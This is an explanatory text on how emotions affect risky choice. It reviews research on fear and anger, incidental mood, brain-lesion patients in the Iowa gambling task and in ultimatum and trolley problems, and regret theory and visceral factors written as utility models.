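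Emotion may still not be the reason people neglect probabilities when choosing between side effects. People can easily combine an amount of money with a probability because both are numbers, but memory loss isn't a number. *Valuing Money and Things* (McGraw, Shafir and Todorov, 2010) argued that this explains why people are less sensitive to probabilities when the outcomes aren't monetary. If so, people would neglect probabilities just as much for a dull outcome with no obvious price as for a frightening one. There is therefore reasonable evidence that this neglect occurs, but weaker evidence that it occurs *because* side effects are upsetting.

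### Fear and anger

The affect heuristic distinguishes only between good and bad feelings. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner thought this was too crude. In their view, an emotion comes with an appraisal, an interpretation of the situation. An angry person typically feels certain about what happened and able to do something about it, while a frightened person feels uncertain and not in control. Lerner and Keltner proposed that people carry these appraisals over to unrelated events. Fear should then make people pessimistic and cautious, and anger should make them optimistic and willing to take risks. Anger should therefore affect choices much as happiness does, since happiness also involves certainty and control. If only the pleasantness of a feeling mattered, anger would have the same effect as fear.

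Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, reported four studies that supported the theory. In one, 75 students answered a questionnaire about their usual emotions and then the disease problem. Fearful students tended to choose the certain programme and angry students the gamble, whether the wording was about lives saved or about deaths. In another, 601 students estimated their chances of experiencing 26 events, such as having a heart attack or marrying someone wealthy, compared with other people's. Angry and happy students were more optimistic than fearful ones. In a third study, with 118 students, the contrast between angry and fearful people was much weaker for events that were clearly controllable or clearly uncontrollable. This fits the theory, since emotion has less influence on how people interpret such events. In the last study, Lerner and Keltner induced fear or anger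 in participants and again found opposite effects.

Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated the first three studies as a single survey of 780 American adults. They collected the data after reviewers had approved their plans. They wanted a larger sample because some of the original results had just reached or just missed the usual threshold for significance, and because in the third study Lerner and Keltner had compared people with extreme scores, which discards information about everyone else.

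The results for optimism mostly agreed with the theory. Fearful people were more pessimistic (a correlation of −0.39 with optimism), and happy people were more optimistic (0.46). Angry people were slightly more pessimistic (−0.15), but they also tend to be fearful and unhappy. Among people with the same levels of fear and happiness, the angrier ones were more optimistic, as the theory predicts.

Even that result depends on the kind of event. With fear and happiness held constant, angrier people thought they were more likely to experience good events, such as a doubled income, but also bad ones, such as cancer. For bad events, anger went with pessimism, just as fear did. This is a difficulty for a theory of risk perception, since most people use "risk" to mean the chance of something bad.

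Willingness to take risks in the disease problem correlated only weakly with anger (0.10, or about 1% of the variation between people), and its correlation with fear (−0.03) was indistinguishable from zero. Because only the prediction about anger held, Lu and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the framework for risk preferences. Chris Chambers, the psychologist who oversaw the peer review, titled his recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework* (2024).

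Lu and colleagues also reported that the wording of the disease problem made no difference, but this null result is probably an artefact of their statistical test. The test appears to have estimated the effect of wording for an imaginary person who scored zero on every emotion scale, although the lowest possible score was 1. Framing effects usually replicate well, and the average responses in this study differed with the wording. On a scale from 1 to 6, where higher numbers mean a stronger preference for the gamble, participants averaged 2.80 when the problem was about lives saved and 3.61 when it was about deaths.

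A survey like this can't show that emotions cause the differences. Fearful people may be pessimistic because their prospects really are worse, in which case both the fear and the pessimism might be reasonable. Lu and colleagues left out the fourth study, which induced emotions, because they wanted to confirm the associations first.

### Carrying an emotion over

To test whether emotions affect decisions, experimenters use something like a film clip or a writing exercise to put groups of people in different emotional states, then ask them to make an unrelated decision. If the groups decide differently, an incidental emotion must have carried over.

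A meta-analysis by Bartholomeyczik, Gusenbauer and Treffers (2022), *The influence of incidental emotions on decision making under risk*, combined 28 experiments of this type. As Lu and colleagues summarise the results, anger made people more willing to choose risky and uncertain options, but there was no evidence that fear, sadness or positive emotions had an effect. It made no detectable difference whether the choices had financial consequences or whether the experimenters described them as gains or losses. The results for anger and fear match Lu and colleagues' own survey, in which anger predicted risk taking and fear did not.

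Anger may not affect everyone equally. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) reports that induced anger increased risk taking significantly more among men than among women, based on three experiments and a combined analysis of them. The riskier options also paid more on average, so angry men earned more than men in a neutral mood, even though their anger had nothing to do with the task. If the riskier options had paid less on average, the same anger would have reduced their earnings.

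The evidence that fear carries over is much weaker. In a prominent 2015 experiment, Cohn and colleagues asked financial professionals to imagine either a stock market crash or a boom. Those who imagined the crash became more fearful and then invested less in a risky asset, with an effect size of 0.42. Cohn and colleagues suggested that fear might help explain why investors avoid risk during a slump.

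Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the priming of risk preferences*, looked for the same effect in 1,939 members of the public. Participants received a sum of money and could invest any part of it, with an even chance of getting back two and a half times their investment or losing it. In the first experiment, participants imagined the crash or the boom, but this hardly changed their feelings. The researchers therefore made the questions more personal in the second experiment, which they ran twice. In the third, participants described a time when they had lost or won money. In the fourth, they memorised adjectives from a story that presented risk as either dangerous or exciting.

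The table below shows how the groups given the negative version differed from those given the positive version. The fear scale runs from 0 to 6, and the general feeling scale runs from −4 (bad) to 4 (good).

| Experiment | People | Fear | General feeling | Share invested (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: imagined crash | 294 | −0.09 | −0.26 | −4.9 |
| 2: personal questions, first run | 391 | +0.77 | −1.64 | +2.5 |
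| 2: personal questions, second run | 402 | +0.49 | −1.07 | −0.2 |
| 3: remembered loss | 451 | +0.72 | −2.31 | −3.1 |
| 4: memorised adjectives | 401 | −0.02 | +0.26 | −1.8 |

None of the differences in investment was statistically significant. Investment dropped most in the first experiment, where fear hadn't risen at all. In the sample where fear rose most, people invested slightly more. When Alempaki and colleagues pooled their data with those of Cohn's team and another group, they got an effect size of 0.08 when the odds were known, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.20. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the person from the positive group would take more risk about 62% of the time with an effect size of 0.42 and 52% of the time with 0.08, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

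Alempaki and colleagues don't describe this as a failed replication, because their participants were not financial professionals. The stakes were also low, with a maximum bonus of $5, and fear rose by less than one point even when the exercise worked. Still, the results make it unlikely that mild, irrelevant fear has much effect on most people's willingness to gamble small sums. They are less relevant to risk-as-feelings, which mainly concerns fear of the risk itself, such as dread of an operation.

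In the three samples where the exercise had changed people's feelings, each extra point of good general mood went with about 1.3 to 2 percentage points more invested. Alempaki and colleagues suggest that general feeling, rather than fear, may affect risk taking. This is possible, but the experiments were too imprecise to confirm it. Based on this correlation, the drop in mood from the exercises should have lowered investment by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points, but the margin of error on each comparison was about twice that.

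Loewenstein and colleagues, however, describe experiments by Alice Isen in which people who received a small gift, such as a bag of sweets, felt happier and became more optimistic about winning a lottery, yet were less willing to gamble. Isen's explanation was that happy people don't want to spoil their mood by losing. If she is right, a good mood can make a win seem more likely and a loss seem worse, and its effect on the choice depends on which change is larger.

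Carry-over may also depend on whether people notice where a feeling comes from. According to the "affect-as-information" hypothesis of Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, people treat a feeling as a reaction to whatever they are judging. When they realise it has an unrelated source, its influence shrinks or disappears. Alempaki and colleagues asked participants to rate their fear immediately after the upsetting exercise and before they invested. This might have reminded some of them why they felt uneasy and helped them set the feeling aside.

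## What happens to choice when emotion is damaged

The experiments on carried-over emotion mostly gave people a mild extra feeling and looked for a change in their choices. Neurologists have instead studied people who lost some of their capacity for feeling through injury or disease. If emotion mostly impairs judgment, these people should make better decisions than everyone else.

### Elliot and the somatic marker hypothesis

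The best-known of these patients is a man whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called "Elliot" in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error*. He appears in the medical literature as EVR, and *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) summarises his history. When he was 35, surgery for a brain tumour damaged both sides of his vmPFC (the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in both feeling and valuing). Until then he had been prudent and responsible. Afterwards he lost his job because he was unreliable and disorganised, and he went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture. His long marriage ended, he had a brief relationship with a disreputable partner, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. He also struggled with small decisions, and would drive along a single street for hours trying to choose a restaurant.

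Yet Elliot scored normally or better on nearly all the standard tests of language, intelligence, attention and planning. Damasio was struck by how calmly Elliot talked about his misfortunes, and came to suspect that his lack of emotion explained his bad decisions.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). Suppose a man once lost his savings to a charming business partner. When a charming stranger later offers him a deal, his stomach tightens and he becomes wary before he reads the contract. According to the hypothesis, the vmPFC stores the link between that kind of situation and that kind of feeling. Such feelings rule out some options early, which leaves fewer to compare by reasoning. Without these markers, Elliot would have had to choose a restaurant by reasoning alone, and he could always have found another argument for a different one.

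*Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of what people know without being able to say it, points out that on Damasio's account the brain often reproduces a feeling without any bodily change. This makes his hypothesis more plausible, since people don't start sweating at every decision, but also harder to test. If the body doesn't react, a defender can say that the brain produced the feeling without it.

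Elliot's history suggests the hypothesis but can't establish it, because the tumour and the operation may have changed more than his emotions. Damasio's group therefore looked for a laboratory task that would reveal the problem the standard tests had missed.

### The Iowa gambling task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task in 1994. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, a player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Each card pays $100 in decks A and B and $50 in decks C and D. Some cards also carry a penalty, and the player has to discover where the penalties are.

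*Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the original penalties card by card. For every ten cards, decks A and B each pay $1,000 and deduct $1,250, a net loss of $250. Deck A spreads the deduction over five penalties of $150 to $350, while deck B takes it in one penalty. Decks C and D each pay $500 and deduct $250, a net gain of $250. Deck C has five penalties of $50, and deck D has one of $250.

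The order of the cards matters as well as the totals. The table shows how far ahead or behind a player would be after drawing the first few cards from each deck.

| Deck | After 2 cards | After 8 cards | After 9 cards | After 10 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$200 | +$150 | $0 | −$250 |
| B | +$200 | +$800 | −$350 | −$250 |
| C | +$100 | +$250 | +$250 | +$250 |
| D | +$100 | +$400 | +$450 | +$250 |

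Deck B looks like the best of the four until its ninth card, so a sensible player will at first prefer a bad deck and then have to change her mind.

Healthy people usually switch away from the bad decks, while people with vmPFC damage tend to stay with them. In 1997 Bechara and colleagues tried to find out why. They measured the skin conductance of ten healthy people and six patients with vmPFC damage during the game. Skin conductance rises when a person sweats slightly. They also stopped the game at intervals to ask the players what they thought was going on.

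The healthy players soon began to sweat a little before they reached for a bad deck. They also started to avoid those decks, and both changes came before they could say that anything was wrong with the decks. Three of the ten never managed to explain the game but still chose well. The patients didn't sweat in anticipation, although *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* notes that their skin still responded to wins and losses after they happened. Three of the six patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

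Bechara and colleagues concluded that a feeling can steer people towards good choices before they know why the choices are good, and that without the feeling, people may choose badly even when they know which choices are good.

### What the players knew

The claim that feeling comes before knowledge depends on how carefully the experimenters asked players what they knew. Bechara's team asked broad questions, such as what players knew about the game and how they felt about it. A player who had noticed that deck B was costing her money might not have thought this worth mentioning, or might have been too unsure to say it.

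In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland gave healthy people the Iowa gambling task with a much more detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. Players who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better, and many knew more than their choices suggested. This removes most of the reason to think that the early choices were unconscious. The skin responses could still have been useful, since a feeling might help someone act on what she knows. Bechara and colleagues replied roughly this way, pointing to the patients who understood the game but played it badly.

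Barnaby Dunn, Tim Dalgleish and Andrew Lawrence reviewed the evidence in 2006 and raised a different doubt. The bad decks have larger wins and penalties, so players might sweat before choosing one because a lot of money is at stake, whether or not they sense that the deck is bad. Tomb and colleagues had tested this in 2002 by rearranging the task so that the good decks had the larger amounts. Players still learned to prefer the good decks, but their skin now responded more strongly before good choices, which suggests that the response wasn't simply a warning. Dunn and colleagues also discussed patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that damages the nerves through which the brain controls sweating and heart rate. These patients did well at the task, although their bodies could hardly produce the markers. Damasio's shortcut within the brain could explain this, but it would make the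 skin responses less relevant.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Simonovic and colleagues found a modest association between anticipatory skin responses and performance. This association does not establish the original claim, because players who have understood the decks might both choose better and sweat at the right moments.

Another, simpler explanation for the patients' failure is the order of the cards. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah suspected that patients with vmPFC damage had trouble giving up their first impression of decks A and B. In 2005 they rearranged the cards so that the penalties appeared early and the bad decks never looked good. These patients then did about as well as healthy people. Patients with damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher up and further out in the frontal lobe, still did badly.

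This can't be the whole explanation either. Schneider and Koenigs describe a card task in which patients with vmPFC damage were slower to learn which of two decks won more often, even before the experimenters swapped the decks. They also cite a study of 344 brain-damaged patients in which poor performance on the Iowa task was most strongly associated with vmPFC damage. That is good evidence that the task depends on the vmPFC, but it doesn't show what the vmPFC contributes. It is not well established that a missing bodily warning causes the patients' well-documented difficulty.

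### Choosing between ordinary things

Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy but not the speed*, explain why simple preferences are a useful test of whether the vmPFC matters for choices other than gambling. Someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla faces no risk and has nothing to learn. She only has to compare how much she wants each at that moment.

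In 2007, Fellows and Farah asked ten patients with vmPFC damage which of two foods, colours or famous people they preferred, for every possible pair. The patients contradicted themselves more often than healthy people did, for example by choosing A over B, B over C, and then C over A.

In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) tested people's choices against an economic rule, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Suppose a shopper can afford either of two baskets and takes the first. Prices then change, and she takes the second even though the first costs less. If she would always like a little more, no fixed ranking of the baskets explains both choices. The axiom forbids such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several baskets. People with vmPFC damage violated it more often than others.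 This was striking because a person's choices satisfy the axiom if and only if some utility function could have produced them.

But a person's choices may contradict each other because her preferences are circular, so that she would choose the third item over the first every time, or because her ordinary ranking shifts from one moment to the next. An experimenter who sees each choice only once can't tell which is happening, so random variation can look like a violated axiom, as it can with the Allais problem.

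Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, therefore made people choose repeatedly. Their participants were 13 patients with vmPFC damage, ten with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe, and 20 healthy people. Each of them compared five artworks, five chocolate bars and five gambles, and faced every pair 15 times. If people always choose by some ranking, but the ranking may vary, their choices must satisfy a condition for any three items X, Y and Z:

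P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1.

For example, someone who chooses X over Y 80% of the time, and Y over Z 80% of the time, must choose X over Z at least 60% of the time to pass. Someone with circular preferences, who usually chose Z over X instead, would fail.

The patients with vmPFC damage passed all 39 of their tests, while the healthy people failed five of 60, four of them involving the gambles. When Yu and colleagues had participants judge other pairs only once, they found the earlier result again, with about 9.9% of the patients' choices being circular, compared with 5.7% of healthy people's. In a model of the choices and response times, the patients' decisions were also noisier than those of either other group, and no other part of the model differed.

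Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would usually pass the test too, because 50% + 50% − 50% is well below 100%. So passing the test doesn't prove that the patients had rankings. But their answers were far from random, which shows that they did. One of the patients who made the most circular choices still picked each of four artworks over the fifth at least 93% of the time.

The damage therefore seems to make preferences less steady without making them incoherent. This unsteadiness may not be specific to vmPFC damage, since patients with other frontal damage made almost as many circular choices (9.1%). According to *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of such research, any effects are small, and the patients can still make decisions readily. These findings suggest a milder problem than Elliot's difficulty choosing a restaurant.

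Other failures concern what the person wants now or will want later. Schneider and Koenigs describe an experiment in which healthy people stopped choosing a food once they had eaten their fill of it, while patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing it. Damage may also make people less patient. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* compared 12 patients with 41 healthy people and found that the patients were more willing to give up a larger sum later for a smaller one now. This is the opposite of what we would expect if emotion caused impatience. Both groups became more patient when they imagined a personal event happening at the time the later sum would arrive. However, Fellows and Farah had found no extra impatience in their own patients in 2005.

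### When damage pays

In 2005, Baba Shiv, George Loewenstein, Bechara and colleagues built a game in which being scared off by a loss hurts players, whereas in the Iowa task being scared off by a large loss helps them. Each player started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round, the player could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss, which either lost the dollar or returned $2.50. A bet returned $1.25 on average, so a player who wanted money should have bet every time. A player who did so had only about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

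Fifteen patients with damage to parts of the brain involved in emotion, including the vmPFC and the amygdala, bet in 84% of the rounds. The 19 healthy players bet in 58%, and seven patients with damage elsewhere in the brain bet in 61%. The difference was greatest after a loss, when the other players bet less often but the patients with damaged emotion circuits hardly changed. Those patients finished with $25.70 on average, compared with $22.80 for the healthy players.

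Some of that difference was luck. Each bet added 25 cents on average, so the patients' extra bets should have earned them about $1.30 more than the healthy players, less than half the actual difference. The patients' greater willingness to bet is the more reliable result. It also fits the Iowa results surprisingly well, because in both games these patients respond little to losing. Ignoring losses leads to worse choices in the Iowa task, where a loss gives information about the deck, but does no harm in the coin-toss game, where one toss gives no information about the next.

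In 2010, Benedetto De Martino, Colin Camerer and Ralph Adolphs studied fear of loss more directly by testing two people with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic condition that had destroyed the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Caltech's account of the study gives the example of an even chance to win $20 or lose $15, which most people refuse. Both patients took such gambles far more often than people of the same age and education, and showed no loss aversion. They still responded normally to how good or risky a gamble was, so they hadn't simply become reckless.

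This is the most direct evidence that loss aversion, at least for money, depends on a part of the brain involved in fear. It fits poorly with Oprea's finding that people show most of the same pattern when there is no risk of loss. Fear and the difficulty of the calculation could both contribute, but two patients are too few to show how much each does.

Damage to the amygdala doesn't eliminate every departure from expected utility. Talmi, Hurlemann and colleagues (2010), in *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, tested two other people with the same disease. They gambled more than healthy people, in line with De Martino's result, but the wording of a problem influenced their choices as much as it does anyone's. Talmi and colleagues had expected otherwise, because amygdala activity had risen and fallen with the framing effect in two earlier brain-scan studies of healthy people.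 The amygdala may be involved in the effect without causing it, or the brains of these patients, who had the disease from birth, may have compensated for the damage as they grew up.

The most striking success is that of a patient known as MJ. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) asked people to choose one of two coloured squares and then bet on whether it would win. Each square won either 30% or 70% of the time, and its odds changed independently about every dozen rounds, so sometimes both squares were good and sometimes neither was. Players should therefore have bet high whenever their chosen square was likely to win, regardless of the other square. Healthy players didn't quite do this. They tended to repeat the size of their last bet, and they bet less when the other square was also good.

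A head injury 29 years earlier had damaged MJ's vmPFC on both sides. He won £114, more than any of the 33 healthy players, who averaged about £14. He picked winning squares only slightly more often than they did (57% against 52%). His advantage came from betting high at the right times, because his bets depended less than theirs on the previous bet and more on the prospects of the chosen square.

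This evidence comes from one man playing one game, in which earnings varied widely. Sixteen patients with damage on only one side were also less biased than healthy players, but they earned no more. It is also unclear whether repeating one's last bet is an emotional habit. Outside the experiment, MJ can take more than half an hour to choose from a restaurant menu, and he sometimes loses his temper for up to an hour over minor things.

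### The Allais problem without regret

A popular explanation for the Allais answers is that people take the sure million because they can imagine the regret they would feel if they gambled and lost it. If so, patients who feel less regret should break the independence axiom less often. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* (Bertoux, Cova and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 14 patients whose dementia typically damages the vmPFC, 13 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 12 healthy people. Participants chose between imaginary investments, such as $10,000 for certain or a 90% chance of $15,000. They also chose between the same two amounts with each chance of winning divided by ten.

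The Alzheimer's patients and healthy people showed the usual pattern. The patients with frontotemporal dementia showed much less of it, so their choices were more consistent with this axiom.

But people who answer carelessly will also show less of the pattern. Bertoux and colleagues checked for this with questions where one option was plainly more attractive. On questions about gains, all three groups did about equally well. On questions about losses, the patients with frontotemporal dementia chose the better option 61% of the time, compared with 74% for healthy people and 81% for Alzheimer's patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real one.

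In a second game, which measured regret, participants learned what they would have won with the other investment and rated their satisfaction. The patients with frontotemporal dementia minded missing out about as much as everyone else. Bertoux and colleagues suggest that these patients might feel regret, or at least know how to report it, without anticipating it when they choose. That would reconcile the result with the theory, but nobody measured whether the patients anticipated regret.

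The second game also shows that coherent choices can still be bad ones. In a typical choice, the safer investment offered an 80% chance of winning $500 and a 20% chance of losing $500, an average gain of $300. The riskier one offered a 20% chance of winning $2,000 and an 80% chance of losing $2,000, an average loss of $1,200. Patients with frontotemporal dementia chose the riskier investment 40% of the time, compared with 14% for healthy people and 9% for Alzheimer's patients.

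The dementia patients also differ from people whose damage comes from tumours or strokes. Healthy people are usually more willing to gamble over losses than over gains. The dementia patients lacked this tendency, but Schneider and Koenigs report that patients with vmPFC lesions show it even more strongly than healthy people. If emotion caused this tendency and vmPFC damage weakened emotion, both groups should have differed from healthy people in the same direction.

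### Fairness

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, say $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A person who cared only about money would accept $1, since the alternative is nothing, but many people turn down such offers. The usual explanation, given in Luo and Yu's *Follow the heart or the head?* (2015), is that unfair treatment makes people angry enough to give up money to reject it.

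In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues looked for signs of that anger in the brain by scanning 19 people as they received offers from human partners and from a computer. The participants refused unfair offers more often when they thought a person had made them, which suggests that they minded the treatment as well as the small sum. Unfair offers also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a region that responds to pain and disgust, and this activity was greater when the participant went on to refuse.

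It is tempting to conclude that disgust made them refuse, but the scan supports this only weakly. Psychologists call the step from an active brain region to a mental state reverse inference, and the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack gave the standard warning about it in 2006. How much an active region reveals depends on how often it is active for other reasons. Suppose the insula responds in 60% of the tasks that disgust people and 30% of those that don't, and that before the scan there was a 20% chance that this task disgusted them. Once the insula lights up, the chance is

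(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 = one third.

If the region responded in only 5% of the other tasks, the chance would be 75%. The insula is closer to the first case, since it becomes active in a great many kinds of experiment. The participants treated people and computers differently, which is better evidence of resentment than the scan.

In 2007, Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that seven patients with vmPFC damage refused unfair offers more often than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. If anger drives the refusals, these patients, whose emotions are blunted, should have refused less often.

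Koenigs and Tranel's explanation was that these patients still feel anger, but the damage may have weakened their ability to control it. Their families often describe them as irritable and easily frustrated. Schneider and Koenigs also describe a rival account, in which the patients felt too little desire for the money rather than too much anger. When experimenters made the money more visible and immediate, the patients' extra refusals became less common, so a promise of $2 at the end of the session may have meant little to them.

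In other games, the patients gave less money to anonymous partners and repaid less to partners who had trusted them with money, so they were not especially committed to treating others fairly themselves.

### Moral dilemmas

In another 2007 experiment, Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave six patients with vmPFC damage a set of moral dilemmas. Some involved directly harming one person to save a larger number, for instance by pushing a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from hitting five people. The patients approved of such sacrifices more often than healthy people or patients with other brain damage did. When the choice involved no direct personal harm, they answered much like the other groups.

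Schneider and Koenigs report that other teams have since found the same thing. In one experiment, the patients also had weaker skin responses while they approved of the harm. This fits the idea that most people recoil from pushing the stranger, and that the patients weigh one life against five because they don't recoil.

Philosophers call the choice to save the larger number utilitarian, but patients with vmPFC damage seem to make it because they give less weight to something that ordinarily counts against harming people, whatever the reasons for the harm. Two other findings make it doubtful that they simply weigh lives more clearly without emotion. They judge failed attempts to harm someone more leniently than healthy people do, apparently because nobody got hurt. And people who suffered the damage in early childhood approve even of violent acts that serve only the person who commits them.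 Neither judgment comes from a concern for the greatest number. The difference between early and late damage also suggests that feelings help children learn moral rules, which adults can partly keep after the feelings have faded.

It is odd that the same kind of damage makes people less troubled by killing a stranger and angrier about an insulting offer. Koenigs and colleagues proposed in 2010 that the patients lack insight into their own feelings. A healthy person who receives an insulting offer notices her irritation, thinks about what acting on it would cost her, and calms down. She also needs to reflect on how her actions affect others before she can feel guilt or sympathy. Someone who can't reflect like this would feel too much anger and too little guilt. The proposal accounts for both results, but it was made after they were known.

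### People with some emotions missing

All of these patients still feel emotion. In Schneider and Koenigs's review, Vietnam veterans with vmPFC damage had less depression and post-traumatic stress than other veterans, and they reported less sadness and guilt. But in another study, patients responded normally when experimenters put them in a good or bad mood, and were generally gloomier than average. One team found that the patients hardly felt regret, while a later team found that they felt it normally. The later team's patients had no damage to the neighbouring lateral orbitofrontal cortex, and a separate group with damage there felt less regret. The earlier team may therefore have attributed an effect of lateral orbitofrontal damage to vmPFC damage.

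The vmPFC is not a single structure with agreed borders, and injuries don't follow borders anyway. A tumour usually damages both sides and grows slowly enough for the brain to adapt. A burst blood vessel causes damage at once, often further back, while a blow to the head damages nerve fibres far from the wound. Because patients are scarce, experimenters often put all three kinds in one group. In the eight studies whose injuries Schneider and Koenigs map, each group had five to ten people. Several of the best-known results, including those on skin responses, coin-toss investments, refused offers and trolley dilemmas, also come from patients on a single register at the University of Iowa, so they are less independent of one another than the number of publications suggests.

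The damage also affects abilities that aren't obviously emotional. Some patients with vmPFC damage sincerely report things that never happened, and some have trouble imagining the future. When experimenters asked them to save money, find a flat or get out of an awkward situation, they had trouble thinking of workable options. Elliot may have felt too little about his business venture, but he may also have been unable to picture how it would go, or to keep in mind from one day to the next how much he wanted it to succeed.

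## Whether emotion can be written into a utility function

Patients with brain damage show that people choose differently when part of their emotional circuitry is missing, but they don't show what feelings contribute to a choice. A defender of expected utility might hope to add feelings to the utility function as one more thing people care about. Someone who acts out of fear or regret would then still be maximising utility, with fear and regret counted as things that lower it.

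How well a utility function can represent an emotion depends on what the emotion does in the decision. The emotion may be an outcome the person wants to avoid, or it may change how much she wants other outcomes. It may also be a quick estimate of how well things are going, or it may interrupt her reasoning and start her on something else. All of these could happen to one person in one evening, so researchers need observations that tell them apart.

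### Regret as an outcome

People regret an outcome by comparing it with what they would otherwise have got. In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built that comparison into a theory of choice. Suppose someone picks option A over option B and gets a utility of a, when B would have given her b. According to regret theory, she ends up with

a + R(a − b).

R is positive if she did better than she would have with B, and negative if she did worse. She works out this total for each way the world might turn out, weights it by the probability, and picks the option with the higher sum. Subtracting B's sum from A's gives the rule that she chooses A if

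p₁ × Q(a₁ − b₁) + … + pₙ × Q(aₙ − bₙ) > 0, where Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d).

If Q grows in proportion to the difference, this is just expected utility. But one large regret may hurt more than two regrets half its size. Suppose Q(1) = 1 and Q(2) = 3, with Q(−1) = −1 and Q(−2) = −3, and take three options whose utilities depend on which of three equally likely states occurs:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
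|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Compared with B, A is worse by 1 in state 1, worse by 1 in state 2 and better by 2 in state 3. The rule gives (−1 − 1 + 3)/3 = 1/3, so she prefers A. The differences between B and C are −1, 2 and −1, and those between C and A are 2, −1 and −1, so she also prefers B to C and C to A. Her preferences form a cycle, even though all three options are the same lottery, an equal chance of 0, 1 or 2. Expected utility theory implies that she should be indifferent between them.

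In each pair she still picks the option that scores highest on a stated objective. But A's score now depends on the option it is compared with, so no single utility function describes her choices. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extended the theory to larger sets of options and showed that such a person need not be caught in an endless series of losing trades.

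Experimenters can test for this kind of regret by changing which payoffs fall in which state while keeping each option's own odds the same. Expected utility predicts no change in people's choices. The direction of any cycle in their preferences also matters. B pays more than A in two of the three states, as C does against B and A does against C. Someone who felt no regret and simply counted states would therefore prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, which is the reverse of the cycle that regret produces.

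Rick and Loewenstein describe the empirical support for regret theory as modest, and suggest that people may take regret into account only when something makes it salient. In their example, the colour that someone draws decides what she wins, and 90% of the time she draws white and gets nothing. Otherwise the gambles pay as follows:

- Gamble A: a 6% chance of winning $45 (red), a 1% chance of winning $30 (green) and a 3% chance of losing $15 (yellow).
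- Gamble B: a 7% chance of winning $45 (red), a 1% chance of losing $10 (green) and a 2% chance of losing $15 (yellow).

B is worth more on average ($2.75 against $2.55), but green wins $30 under A and loses $10 under B, so anyone who picks B can easily imagine regretting it. The colours can be reassigned without changing the chance of any payoff in either option. Green now takes one percentage point of B's chance of winning $45, and a new colour, blue, takes B's $10 loss and a third of A's chance of losing $15. B then pays at least as much as A on every colour, which removes the obvious occasion for regret.

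Someone who switches from A to B after the relabelling may be responding to regret or to the number of winning and losing colours. In the original version, A has two winning colours and one losing colour, while B has one winning and two losing. After the relabelling, each gamble has two winning and two losing colours. A switch would therefore be weak evidence of regret unless the experimenter also measured what people expected to feel.

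People are not especially good at predicting regret either. Rick and Loewenstein describe a study in which passengers leaving a subway station imagined having just missed a train. They expected to feel more regret if they missed it by one minute than by five. For passengers who really had just missed a train, the margin made no difference to how much regret they felt. A follow-up suggested that people don't foresee how quickly they will stop blaming themselves. So even someone who follows regret theory exactly may be optimising with inaccurate predictions of regret.

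### Feelings that change what matters

When a person is hungry, food matters more to her and most other things matter less. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) used states like this, which he called visceral factors, to explain why people often knowingly act against their own interests. His examples include hunger, thirst, sexual desire, moods and emotions, physical pain and drug cravings. Each is pleasant or unpleasant in itself and also changes how desirable other things seem.

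A simple way to write this down is to let the weights on a person's goals depend on his state, s:

U(option, s) = w₁(s) × u₁(option) + w₂(s) × u₂(option) + …

Suppose a man with a bad back can take a strong painkiller, but it would leave him unfit to drive to his daughter's concert. Taking the pill scores 10 for relief and 0 for the concert, and going without it scores 0 for relief and 10 for the concert. On a mild day he gives relief a weight of 0.3 and the concert 0.7, so taking the pill scores 3, going without it scores 7, and he chooses the concert. When the pain flares up, the weights swap and he takes the pill.

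It can be rational for pain to change the weight a person gives to relief. Relief is worth more to someone in more pain, much as an umbrella is worth more in the rain, and a utility function can include the person's level of pain. But Loewenstein also held that a visceral factor, such as pain or craving, has a disproportionate effect on behaviour while it lasts. An alcoholic finds it hard to have just one drink because the taste and smell of the first set off a craving for the next. One way to tell a sensible change of weights from a distorted one is to see whether the person tries to limit his own future choices, for example by asking his wife to lock up the whisky. He would have no reason to do this if he trusted his future weights.

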